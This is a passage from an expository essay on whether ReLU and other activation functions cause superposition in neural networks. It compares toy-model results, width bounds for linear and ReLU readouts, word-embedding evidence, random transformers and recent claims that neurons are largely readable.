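The last column shows what happens without the ReLU. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear estimate of f₁ is h/2 plus a constant, which leaves half of the variance of f₁ unexplained. The same is true of f₂. The two errors add up to the variance of one feature, which equals the error from keeping one feature and guessing the other.

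A linear network can therefore do as well with overlap as without it, but no better. In the toy model, where the same weights both compress and reconstruct, it can do this by shortening the two opposite directions from length 1 to about 0.71. Any other pair of weights whose squares add up to 1 gives the same loss. If one feature is more important than the other, the best linear network keeps only the more important one. Every feature in the 20-feature experiment has a different importance, which is why the linear network showed no overlap. With equal importances, overlap in a linear network would not be surprising.

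The ReLU readout, by contrast, explains about 95% of each feature's variance at p = 0.1 and 99.5% at p = 0.01. The 99.5% is slightly higher than the 99% that Shi and colleagues' formula gives for features that are either fully present or absent.

The threshold of 4/7 is less general. For features that are either fully present or absent, the expected loss from overlap is 2p², and the threshold is 1/3 if the network outputs the average value of the feature it leaves out. Shi and colleagues give 1/2 because in their comparison the network outputs zero for that feature. Overlap is worthwhile at a higher p for features with a range of values because the error on each feature is only the smaller of the two values.

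### Sharp transitions between ignoring, sharing and dedicating

Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance I of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, keeping the importance of the first at 1, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting. They compared the results with the calculated losses of three arrangements, in which the network ignores the second feature, ignores the first, or stores both in opposite directions. For the data above, the costs are:

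- ignoring the second feature: I(p/3 − p²/4)
- ignoring the first feature: p/3 − p²/4
- sharing the dimension: (1 + I)p²/6

When p = 0.3, ignoring the second feature is best if its importance is below 0.24, and sharing the dimension is best if its importance is between 0.24 and about 4.2. Above that, it is best to dedicate the dimension to the second feature and ignore the first. If the features are rarer, sharing is best over a wider range of importances.

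The loss for each of the three arrangements changes smoothly, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where two of the losses cross. When sharing becomes better than ignoring, the best length for the second feature's direction jumps from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and saw similar jumps in the trained networks. With three features in two dimensions, the choices are similar, except that an important third feature can also get its own dimension while the other two share the remaining one.

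These formulas compare three chosen arrangements, not every possible set of weights. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases. He found that some of the transitions are smooth. For instance, the best length for two opposite directions depends on p, rising from 1 for very rare features to about 1.06 at p = 4/7.

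McGrath also found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed. When both features are common and important, their directions can point the same way, each with a length of about 0.71. Both outputs are then the average of the two features. This overlap probably helps without sparsity only because the network has no biases. Without biases, a network outputs zero for a feature it leaves out, which gives a loss of p/3. Pointing both directions the same way gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which a network with biases can achieve by keeping one feature and outputting the mean of the other. The shared direction explains only half of the variance of each feature, so it wouldn't count as superposition under a strict tolerance.

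There are further transitions among networks that share dimensions. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. A feature with its own dimension has a D of 1, and one in an opposite pair has a D of 1/2. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. Individual features clustered at values such as 3/4, 2/3 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to the toy model. For the view that overlap is worthwhile, it matters more that features move to overlapping arrangements as they become rarer, as the calculated losses predict.

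However, overlap in a trained network doesn't prove that overlap lowers the loss. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 features. With only 20 features, each could have had its own dimension, so there should have been no superposition. Yet in the first run, about 8% of features were classified as superposed when each was present 5% of the time, and about 82% when each was present 1% of the time. This happened because the networks were trained too little. Rare features give a network few examples to learn from, so unfinished training is most easily mistaken for superposition in the same sparse settings where superposition is most worthwhile. In the experiment, superposition also dominated at lower sparsity when there were more features per dimension.

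### From two features to thousands

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) applies the two-feature calculation to wider networks to prove that a network without overlap is never optimal when features are independent and rare. Suppose a network gives each of m features its own perpendicular direction and ignores the rest. It can then represent one of the ignored features in the direction opposite to a feature it already represents. For the data above, this removes p/3 − p²/4 of error and adds p²/3. At p = 0.01, the error removed is about a hundred times the error added.

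The number of features worth adding is harder to determine. Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU version of the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average, and varied the number of dimensions. Narrow networks represented some features with directions of nearly equal length and gave the rest directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. The number of represented features always exceeded the number of dimensions, and it rose with width until the network represented every feature.

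They explain this transition by comparing the cost of leaving a feature out with the cost of including it. If E features are present on average, leaving one out costs an amount proportional to E/d, whatever the width. Including it costs an amount proportional to (E²/md) log(d/E), because the interference grows with the number of features present and shrinks as the network gets wider. The two costs are comparable at a width of about

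m* ∼ E log(d/E)

For 10,000 features with 50 present, this is about 265 dimensions, times a constant that depends on how the feature values vary. In narrower networks, most of the loss comes from ignored features and falls slowly as width increases. In wider networks, most of it comes from interference and falls roughly in proportion to 1/m.

The transition is continuous in these networks but abrupt in the two-feature case. The results are compatible because each feature in a narrow network is still either represented or not, and only the proportion of represented features changes gradually. When some features are more common, the network represents the rarest ones last and gives the common ones more capacity.

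Guo and colleagues point out that the loss of some open language models also falls in inverse proportion to width. The toy model predicts this for a network that represents all its features, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet established the mechanism in language models.

These results concern the average squared error. Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask instead whether the same ReLU readout can identify which features are present when each is fully present or absent. They prove that it can do so with high probability if the directions are well spread out and the average number of features present is at most on the order of m/log d. To guarantee success for every combination of features, the number present must be at most on the order of √m. Ignoring constants, a layer with 10,000 dimensions and a million features could handle about 700 random features at once, but only about 100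 in the worst case. A network can therefore benefit from superposition on typical inputs and still fail on unusual ones.

Nonlinearities other than ReLU can also make superposition worthwhile. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, replaced ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and let features take negative as well as positive values. They measured how much a network can reduce the loss compared with always outputting zero. For a linear network, the reduction is at most of the order of pm, which perpendicular directions can already achieve. With a cubic output and overlapping directions, it can be of the order of pm³, provided that there are more than m³ features and that each is present with a probability p below about 1/m³. With m = 10 dimensions, the linear network's reduction is at most 10p, while the cubic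 network's can reach 1,000p, again ignoring constants.

Cubing works because it shrinks small numbers much more than large ones. Interference of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while a correct reading of 1 stays at 1. No range of inputs turns a cubic unit off, so the benefit of overlap can't depend on units switching off or on gradients being exactly zero. Overlap can help as long as the readout suppresses small values relative to large ones. The cubic result supports the general claim about nonlinearity more strongly than the ReLU experiments do, although how much overlap is beneficial still varies with the activation function. The theorem concerns the lowest possible loss and doesn't show that training would reach it.

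### What the toy model assumes

The experimenters choose the features, and the loss rewards the network for reproducing each one. Nobody has a list of the features for a language model, which is trained to predict text, so representing a feature reduces its loss only if that improves the predictions. A rare feature may also be more useful in combination with others than alone, which a fixed importance for each feature can't express.

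The features in the main experiments are also independent, which makes the ReLU more important than it might be if they were correlated. Elhage and colleagues found that when pairs of features always occurred together, the network overlapped their directions if they were rare, but merged each pair into a single direction if they were common. In experiments with words from passages of text, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, even with a ReLU on the output. A linear network learns the same circle, because the circle depends on correlations between the words. With six or more dimensions, the ReLU network switched to opposite pairs, in which the ReLU removes the interference. As the number of dimensions approached the number of features, the directions became perpendicular. The activation function may therefore contribute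 little to some of the overlap on realistic data.

This view also assumes a bottleneck. The toy network has fewer dimensions than features by design, so it can only ignore features or overlap them. Elhage and colleagues could remove the superposition by penalising large hidden activations, but this raised the loss, which is good evidence that overlap is worthwhile at a fixed width. But designers of real networks are usually limited by computation, and could in principle use more neurons and run only a few of them on each input, as mixture-of-experts models do more coarsely. In preliminary work, Elhage and colleagues found that superposition did not seem optimal if only active neurons counted towards the computation used.

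The toy model's most important assumption for the question of cause is where it applies the ReLU. The ReLU acts on the output, which has a separate unit for each feature, so the 20-feature network has 20 ReLU units to filter out interference between features stored in 5 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues justify this by saying that an activation function will be involved whenever a real network uses its features for computation. That is reasonable, but neurons in a transformer mix features, and there may be far fewer neurons than features. The toy model doesn't test whether a layer of such neurons could filter out interference as well as one with a separate unit for each feature.

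It also doesn't test what happens when the overlapping features pass through an activation function. Elhage and colleagues tried adding a ReLU to the hidden layer. Many features then lined up with individual neurons, although neurons still represented several features each when the features were rare enough. But reconstructing the input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and when the hidden layer had biases, the network learned positive ones that kept its neurons in the range where ReLU is linear. They considered this a serious weakness and turned to computing absolute values, a task that requires the hidden ReLU.

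## The view that limited width, sparse data and training cause superposition

In the toy model, ReLU makes overlap worthwhile by removing interference. But a network might be able to tolerate a little interference without removing it. On this view, superposition occurs because layers are narrow, few features are present at once, and training starts from random weights. The activation function may help, but superposition would occur without it.

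### What a linear readout can recover

Two random directions in a space with m dimensions are almost perpendicular when m is large. If every coordinate is +1/√m or −1/√m at random, the dot product of two directions is typically about 1/√m in size, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. If features are represented by such directions, a linear readout of one feature picks up only a little of each of the others.

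In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions this takes. They require one linear readout to recover every feature to within ε on every input with at most k features present. This is possible if no two directions have a dot product larger than ε/k, because the interference from k features then can't exceed ε. Random directions can meet this condition when the number of dimensions, m, is about 4k² ln(d)/ε².

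Suppose there are a million features and ε is 1/2, which is just enough to tell a feature at full strength from an absent one. This construction needs about 22,000 dimensions when 10 features are present at once. When 100 are present, it needs about 2.2 million, which is more than the million needed to give every feature its own dimension.

Garg and colleagues also proved that linear readouts cannot do much better, because they need a width m of at least order k² log(d/k)/log k. Their proof uses the matrix of dot products between the d readout directions and the d feature directions. This matrix has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. If m is too small, the matrix must also have so many large off-diagonal entries that some readout responds noticeably to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input containing those k features produces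 an error larger than ε.

Sparse optimisation, which is nonlinear, needs far fewer dimensions. One such method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced h. Earlier work on compressed sensing proved that, for suitable feature directions, this method recovers every input exactly with a width of the order of k log(d/k), which is nearly linear in k.

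A ReLU on each readout is much less powerful than sparse optimisation. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't lower the required width below their bound when the task is to tell whether each feature is present. An increasing function never reverses the order of two readings. If a ReLU readout is positive exactly when a feature is present, the underlying linear reading must be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a cut-off on the linear reading would work just as well.

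The quadratic growth comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead takes a fixed set of k features, draws the directions at random, and allows a probability δ that some reading is off by more than ε. Without other noise, it is then enough to have

m ≥ 2k ln(2d/δ)/ε²

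For a million features, an ε of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 1,500 dimensions when 10 features are present and 15,000 when 100 are present. In Vompa's simulations, which had up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, a slightly sharper version of the calculation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

The widths that Ivanitskiy and colleagues found for a ReLU readout, described earlier, grow at the same two rates. So ReLU doesn't appear to change how the width needed to identify the features grows. This is a strong argument that ReLU is not what lets a layer represent many features.

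It is a weaker argument about why a network would use that room. The theorems limit the error on each feature separately, while the toy model's loss is the sum of the squared errors on all of them. In the earlier example of a million features in 22,000 dimensions, with 10 present at full strength, the reading for each absent feature is typically off by only 0.02, but the squared errors add up to about 450. Outputting zero for every feature would give a total error of 10, and the best possible linear readout would still leave about 9.8. A ReLU readout with a bias of −0.1 would reduce the total to about 0.1, nearly all of it from reading the 10 present features slightly too low.

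With a linear readout, a network that minimises this loss therefore gains almost nothing from superposition, even though applying a cut-off to each reading would identify the features correctly. The cut-off is a nonlinear function, so a network needs a nonlinearity somewhere after the layer to benefit from it.

### Word senses in word embeddings

Word embeddings are an early example of apparent superposition without an activation function. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, and no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the vector for an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words:

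v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, drawn match) + …

In their model of how text arises, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average of its contexts. The contexts of "tie" mix the contexts of its different senses, so its vector is an average of the senses' vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs. This averaging happens because the senses share a word, even if the space has enough dimensions to represent them separately.

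Arora and colleagues tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and comparing the resulting vectors with the ones they predicted. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. A similarity of 1 would mean the directions matched exactly.

To find the senses of real words, they used sparse coding, which approximates each word vector as a combination of a few vectors from a shared set. They call these vectors atoms of discourse and found about 2,000 useful ones, each corresponding to a narrow topic such as clothing. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), which builds on this method, reports that it uses more atoms than the embedding has dimensions. According to its summary of the original results, the atoms captured English word senses about as well as a competent non-native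 speaker.

The evidence for superposition is that the atoms found by sparse coding correspond to recognisable topics and word senses. Having more atoms than dimensions isn't evidence in itself, because the researcher chooses the number of atoms. Word senses may be a special case, though, because a neuron that responds to several meanings of the same word form, such as "bank", is responding to something its inputs have in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that such neurons confound measures of superposition in language models.

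Word embeddings also involve nonlinearity. In the model that Arora and colleagues use, the probability of a word w in a context c is proportional to exp(c · v(w)), and they describe the embedding methods as highly nonlinear. Sparse coding, the method used to read the vectors, is also nonlinear. Word embeddings are therefore good evidence that superposition doesn't require an activation function on the coordinates that hold the features, but they can't show that it would occur in a fully linear system. The same is true of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues also expect superposition to be possible there, but neurons with activation functions read from it.

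### A toy model without ReLU

A more direct test is to remove the ReLU from the toy model and change what the network is trained to do. Two researchers tried this in a short experiment and posted it on a forum, warning that they weren't confident in the findings. They used 100 features and two dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and usually some other features with values of at most 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target's output.

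After training, the researchers presented each feature alone and checked whether its own output was the highest. In the run they describe in most detail, 31 of the 100 features passed this test, although more than 99% of the training examples had contained some interference. When the training examples contained only the target, more than 50 passed. The researchers conclude that ReLU is essential to superposition only under certain assumptions about the loss.

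One reply on the forum was that ignoring the absent features makes the task unrealistically easy. A real network has to store features and also read them without mistaking absent ones for present ones. The objection is serious because a loss that ignores absent features doesn't penalise most of the interference, and so permits overlap. If a training example contains only the target feature, at value x, the target's output is |w|²x, where w is its direction. The loss is zero whenever |w| is 1, regardless of the angles between directions, so all 100 features could point the same way without increasing the loss.

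The researchers acknowledge that choosing which output to score may act as a hidden nonlinearity. Their test adds another by finding the highest of 100 outputs. A linear readout from two dimensions can explain at most about 2% of the variance of 100 features on average. The features are therefore in superposition only for a decoder that can compare the outputs and pick one.

But real networks do have components like that. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(score) by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Its training loss depends on the probability of the correct token, so interference matters only if it brings another token's score close to the correct token's score. Suppose 100 tokens have vectors of length about 52, evenly spaced around a circle, and each token's score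 is the dot product of its vector with h. The scores are then a linear function of h, with no ReLU involved. If h equals one token's vector, softmax gives that token a probability of 99%.

The objective or a later layer, then, supplies the missing nonlinearity. This is consistent with the claim that something nonlinear makes overlap worthwhile when features are independent, but it undermines the narrower claim that activation functions are responsible. If a language model's ReLU neurons were replaced with linear ones, its softmax could still make superposition useful in the final layer.

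The data can also determine whether superposition is worthwhile, even when the nonlinearity stays the same. Shi and colleagues describe a quadratic toy model in which independent features with a mean of zero share dimensions only if their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, is above 3. If a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability when present, and zero otherwise, its kurtosis is 1/p, where p is the probability that it is present. Sharing can therefore be optimal only when p is below 1/3. Making the features more common than that would remove superposition from this model, just as removing the ReLU does from the original toy model. If superposition requires both sparse features and a nonlinearity, an experiment that varies only one of them can't show that the other merely helps.

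### Features that share a neuron by accident

Training can also make features overlap even when the overlap has no benefit. *Incidental polysemanticity* found that features in a toy network sometimes share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them, and it predicts how often this should happen.

Training penalises hidden activations, which removes all but one of each feature's weights. If a feature's direction has length L, the reconstruction loss makes each of its weights w grow at a rate proportional to (1 − L²)w, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − L²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As L approaches 1, this threshold rises until only one weight is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start of training.

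With m neurons, two features have a probability of 1/m of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. Half of these collisions involve weights with opposite signs, which are the ones that survive. Since d features form about d²/2 pairs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

d²/(4m)

For 256 features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is 64 out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

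The activation function plays no part in the first half of this derivation, since the hidden layer has no ReLU and the penalty aligns features with neurons. Random initialisation and the penalty also cause the collisions, but the output ReLU allows the half with opposite signs to persist. Without it, the weights in those collisions would also be under pressure to shrink, and the predicted number of polysemantic neurons would fall from d²/(4m) to roughly zero.

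*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that ReLU might not be the only way to do this. If two features never occur in the same context, later layers could use the context to tell them apart. Those layers would still have to be nonlinear, because a linear layer can only add the context's contribution to its output and can't use the context to switch between two interpretations.

These collisions are also not superposition in the sense of having more features than dimensions. When two features share a neuron in a network with 256 features and 256 neurons, another neuron has no feature. Widening a layer until it has one neuron per feature therefore wouldn't prevent collisions. Changing the training might, because sharing a neuron doesn't reduce the loss. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise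 to their incoming weights, and training further in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) also found that the proportion of neurons representing a single feature was highest when there was one neuron per feature and fell in wider networks, although the decline may partly reflect too little training. In the same experiments, neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common, whereas superposition in the ReLU toy model decreases as features become more common. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a poor guide to whether sparse data cause superposition.

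### Sparse features in untrained transformers

If superposition depended on training, networks with random weights should not have it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In some versions they also replaced the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

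They scored the results by having another language model describe what activated each direction the autoencoder found, then testing whether the description predicted which tokens would activate it. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. In many cases, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both kinds of model about equally well. A good score on these measures is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found features the network learned.

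Heap and colleagues found that the features in trained and random models differed in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, most features responded to only one token or a few, and this changed little with depth.

One explanation is that the data already contains superposition and a random network preserves it. If an input x is a sum of sparse features along overlapping directions, then multiplying x by any matrix W gives another such sum, with each direction multiplied by W. Random token embeddings would be enough to produce such an input. In 768 dimensions, random unit vectors have dot products of about 0.04, so they can represent 50,000 tokens along nearly perpendicular directions without training. This would also explain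 why the features in random models correspond to single tokens.

A control experiment by Heap and colleagues fits this explanation. They took a trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The autoencoders' scores fell to about chance, even though the model's weights and activation functions were unchanged. The autoencoders needed each token to have the same vector every time. Heap and colleagues also discuss earlier work on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful concepts are more often rare in language than in chess, so sparse features of language tend to have recognisable meanings even without training.

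The other explanation is that a random network adds superposition. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data in superposition, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, through a random two-layer ReLU network. They measured how well autoencoders could reconstruct the inputs and outputs from a few directions. The data in superposition was much easier to reconstruct sparsely than the noise, but the difference was small after both had passed through the network. GloVe word vectors differed less from noise than the artificial data did, and they too became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. Both explanations have some support, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in transformers.

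A linear network would preserve superposition already in the data, as the multiplication by W shows. But a linear map can only turn Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise, so any sparse structure that the random network adds must come from the ReLU. That structure may not be superposition, because an autoencoder can find a sparse description of data that were not made from sparse features. Repeating the transformer experiment without activation functions would show how much of the apparent superposition they contribute.

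## The view that neuron-wise nonlinearity works against superposition

In the toy model, the ReLU acts on an output with a separate unit for each feature. In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on the neurons that hold the features, and some researchers think it discourages superposition there rather than encouraging it. The function distorts a mixture of features but preserves a feature that has its own neuron. This would push features onto separate neurons, and superposition would occur mainly in the residual stream. Much of the evidence from language models comes from a dispute that began in October 2026 over whether their neurons are readable after all.

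### Why features gain from lining up with neurons

Two linear layers in a row compute W₂W₁x. If R is any rotation matrix, its transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation, so

W₂W₁x = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x

As in the residual stream, the rotated network computes the same function, so minimizing the loss does not push features to line up with the coordinates.

If an activation function σ acts between the two layers, the rotation is harmless only if σ(Rz) = Rσ(z) for every z. ReLU does not meet this condition for most rotations. For example, ReLU turns z = (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating z by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Reordering the neurons is still harmless, because it doesn't mix their values. SwiGLU and bilinear layers don't meet the condition either, since they multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

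Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, describes nonlinear layers without this restriction. A function that changes only the length of a vector, by an amount that depends only on that length, passes the test for every rotation. In a network with such functions, one can rotate the layers on either side of a weight matrix until each unit connects to just one unit in the next layer, without changing the network's output. The units are then an arbitrary choice of coordinates. According to Bird, neurons are distinct units only because ordinary activation functions treat each coordinate separately.

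This shows that the neuron axes differ from other directions, but not that features should align with them. The earlier example of "French" and "mentions a dog" shows why they might. If each feature has its own neuron and is never negative, ReLU passes both values on unchanged. If the two directions are at 45 degrees to the axes, ReLU sets the first neuron's value to zero whenever f₂ exceeds f₁. A text with f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1 and a text with f₁ = f₂ = 0.5 then both give the outputs (0, 0.71), so no later layer can distinguish them. A linear layer would have kept both values. If later layers depend on both values, training can lower the loss by turning the features back towards the axes.

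A network can avoid the damage in other ways, such as by using large positive biases to keep both neurons in the range where ReLU is linear. This happened in the toy networks to which Elhage and colleagues added a hidden ReLU. The argument also applies less to a layer with more features than neurons, because the features can't each have their own axis. It implies that sharing a neuron does some harm, but leaving a feature out may do more, and rare features did share neurons in those toy networks.

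### Moving and removing the special directions

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), George Bird tested the symmetry argument in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Bird moved the special directions away from the neuron axes by using activation functions that apply tanh along other directions. One network, trained on images of handwritten digits, had 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

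Bird swept a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through the planes spanned by pairs of special directions, the ones the activation function singles out, and counted the activations inside it. The count rose and fell in step with the special directions only after training. Across the networks tested, activations gathered around the special directions or directly between them, and did not concentrate around the neuron axes when those axes differed from the special directions.

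A second set of experiments removed the special directions altogether. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh, which acts on each neuron separately, with a version that acts on the length of the whole vector:

f(z) = tanh(‖z‖) · z/‖z‖

The two functions have the same effect on any vector along a neuron axis and differ only on other vectors. Bird trained five networks of each kind, with 18 neurons in the compressed layer, to reconstruct small colour photographs. The networks were otherwise identical.

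With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams along the neuron axes or halfway between them, while with the rotation-symmetric version they mostly spread out smoothly. Bird plotted only activations close to a plane through two neuron axes. During training, the number of plotted points rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in the networks with ordinary tanh, but stayed at about 2,000 in the rotation-symmetric networks. Leaky ReLU and a rotation-symmetric counterpart showed a similar contrast. Deeper rotation-symmetric networks formed some clusters, but not along the neuron axes.

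Bird measured a layer before the first activation function, so tanh can't have concentrated the activations into beams directly. It must have acted through the gradients, which changed the weights that produce the layer. This is good evidence that an activation function can steer training towards particular directions, which is one of the senses of "cause" set out at the start.

These results are much weaker evidence that activation functions reduce superposition. A beam halfway between two axes activates both neurons equally, so it doesn't give a feature its own neuron. Bird also suggests that superposition of distinct feature directions may arise only because activation functions act neuron by neuron, which is almost the opposite conclusion. The rotation-symmetric networks mostly had no distinct directions that could overlap. On the same task, networks with ordinary tanh first arranged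 their beams at right angles, while those with Leaky ReLU formed opposite pairs without that first stage. The toy model offers a possible reason. Opposite pairs help in that model because ReLU treats positive and negative values differently, which tanh does not.

The plots show where inputs cluster, as judged by eye by Bird, but not how many features a later layer could recover, which the definition of superposition requires. The networks are also tiny, with at most 32 neurons in the compressed layer.

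Lining up representations with neurons may also make reconstruction less accurate. The rotation-symmetric networks reconstructed unseen images more accurately in every comparison on photographs with standardised pixel values. There were exceptions without standardisation, and Bird treats the results as preliminary. Smooth representations may suit reconstruction because it depends on fine distinctions that a network can discard in a task such as classification.

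### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) applies a similar view to language models. Linsefors expects a typical well-trained transformer to use something like superposition in its residual stream, but not among its MLP neurons. The claim is limited to models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere.

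Linsefors argues that if the residual stream and the neurons both used superposition, the total interference would be too large. Suppose a stream with 4,096 dimensions holds 10,000 features along random directions, and 100 of them are present with strength 1. The reading for an absent feature is then typically off by about 0.16. With a cut-off at 0.5, about 7 of the 10,000 features would falsely appear present. If superposition among the neurons added an equal amount of independent noise, the typical error would rise only to 0.22, but about 120 features would falsely appear present.

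Linsefors also sees much more need for compression in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons in total, and they all write to the same 4,096-dimensional stream. Even if every neuron computed exactly one feature, the stream would need superposition to keep more than a small fraction of those features available to later layers.

A network could tolerate more noise if it corrected errors along the way, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile, because neurons that clean up existing features are not free to compute new ones. This is the least certain of the reasons, because the amount of computation lost depends on how much a layer can compute despite the noise, which is a question for the theory of computation in superposition.

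The last reason is a measurement made with VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents. VPD found fewer live subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If each subcomponent does one thing, the layers compute fewer things than they have neurons. Of the four reasons, this one comes closest to counting features directly, but the count depends on the method, which could merge several rare functions into one subcomponent or miss them.

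A fact doesn't need its own neuron, which is one reply to the objection that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have about a million possible combinations, so a model could identify a million people or places by combining a few broad properties. Whether such combinations count as superposition depends on how "feature" is defined.

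### Unrelated jobs or offshoots of one job

A 2022 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread described polysemantic neurons as an especially severe problem in transformer language models. In 2023, researchers publishing in the same thread decomposed the MLP activations of a one-layer model into more features than the layer had neurons, because they believed that the layer used superposition. On their scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Researchers at OpenAI, also in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

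In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. The paper begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers found some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

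Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the original architecture had overloaded its later layers, and that weak interpretability tools had made the problem look worse than it was.

Versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds. On Cammarata's account, then, a network short of room groups related features, whereas the toy model suggests it should put unrelated rare features together.

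Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues described a car feature that appeared to spread across several dog neurons. They interpreted this as a way of storing the feature. Cammarata now says that it can't be storage because no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

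The activation function can't fully explain these results, because the original InceptionV1 already applied ReLU to each neuron and its last layer was still nearly unreadable. Cammarata's results are therefore evidence against superposition as the explanation for those neurons, but they don't show that ReLU prevented it.

Cammarata's main idea for language models is recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one feature and comes to respond to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the features it responds to were unrelated.

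For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. A SwiGLU neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, because its linear branch can have either sign, and each sign of the output is a pole. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

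These percentages depend on how Cammarata distinguishes one job from two, and on how many weak activations are counted. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* may also activate weakly on text about other voyages or steam engines. Some apparent second jobs were artifacts of the tools. One tool used only the preceding words, which hid the fact that the *Titanic* neuron was often predicting the word "boat". In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, about 97% of the neurons Cammarata examined were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata regards the essay as a working hypothesis and the percentages as a rough guide.

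Counting by poles also hides one form of superposition. If a neuron's positive pole has one job and its negative pole has an unrelated one, the neuron represents two features in one dimension, as in h = f₁ − f₂, the simplest case of superposition in the toy model. Each pole would still count as having a single job, so the 90% estimate is compatible with nearly two features per neuron. To rule this out, researchers would need to report how often both poles of a neuron are in use and how often their jobs are related.

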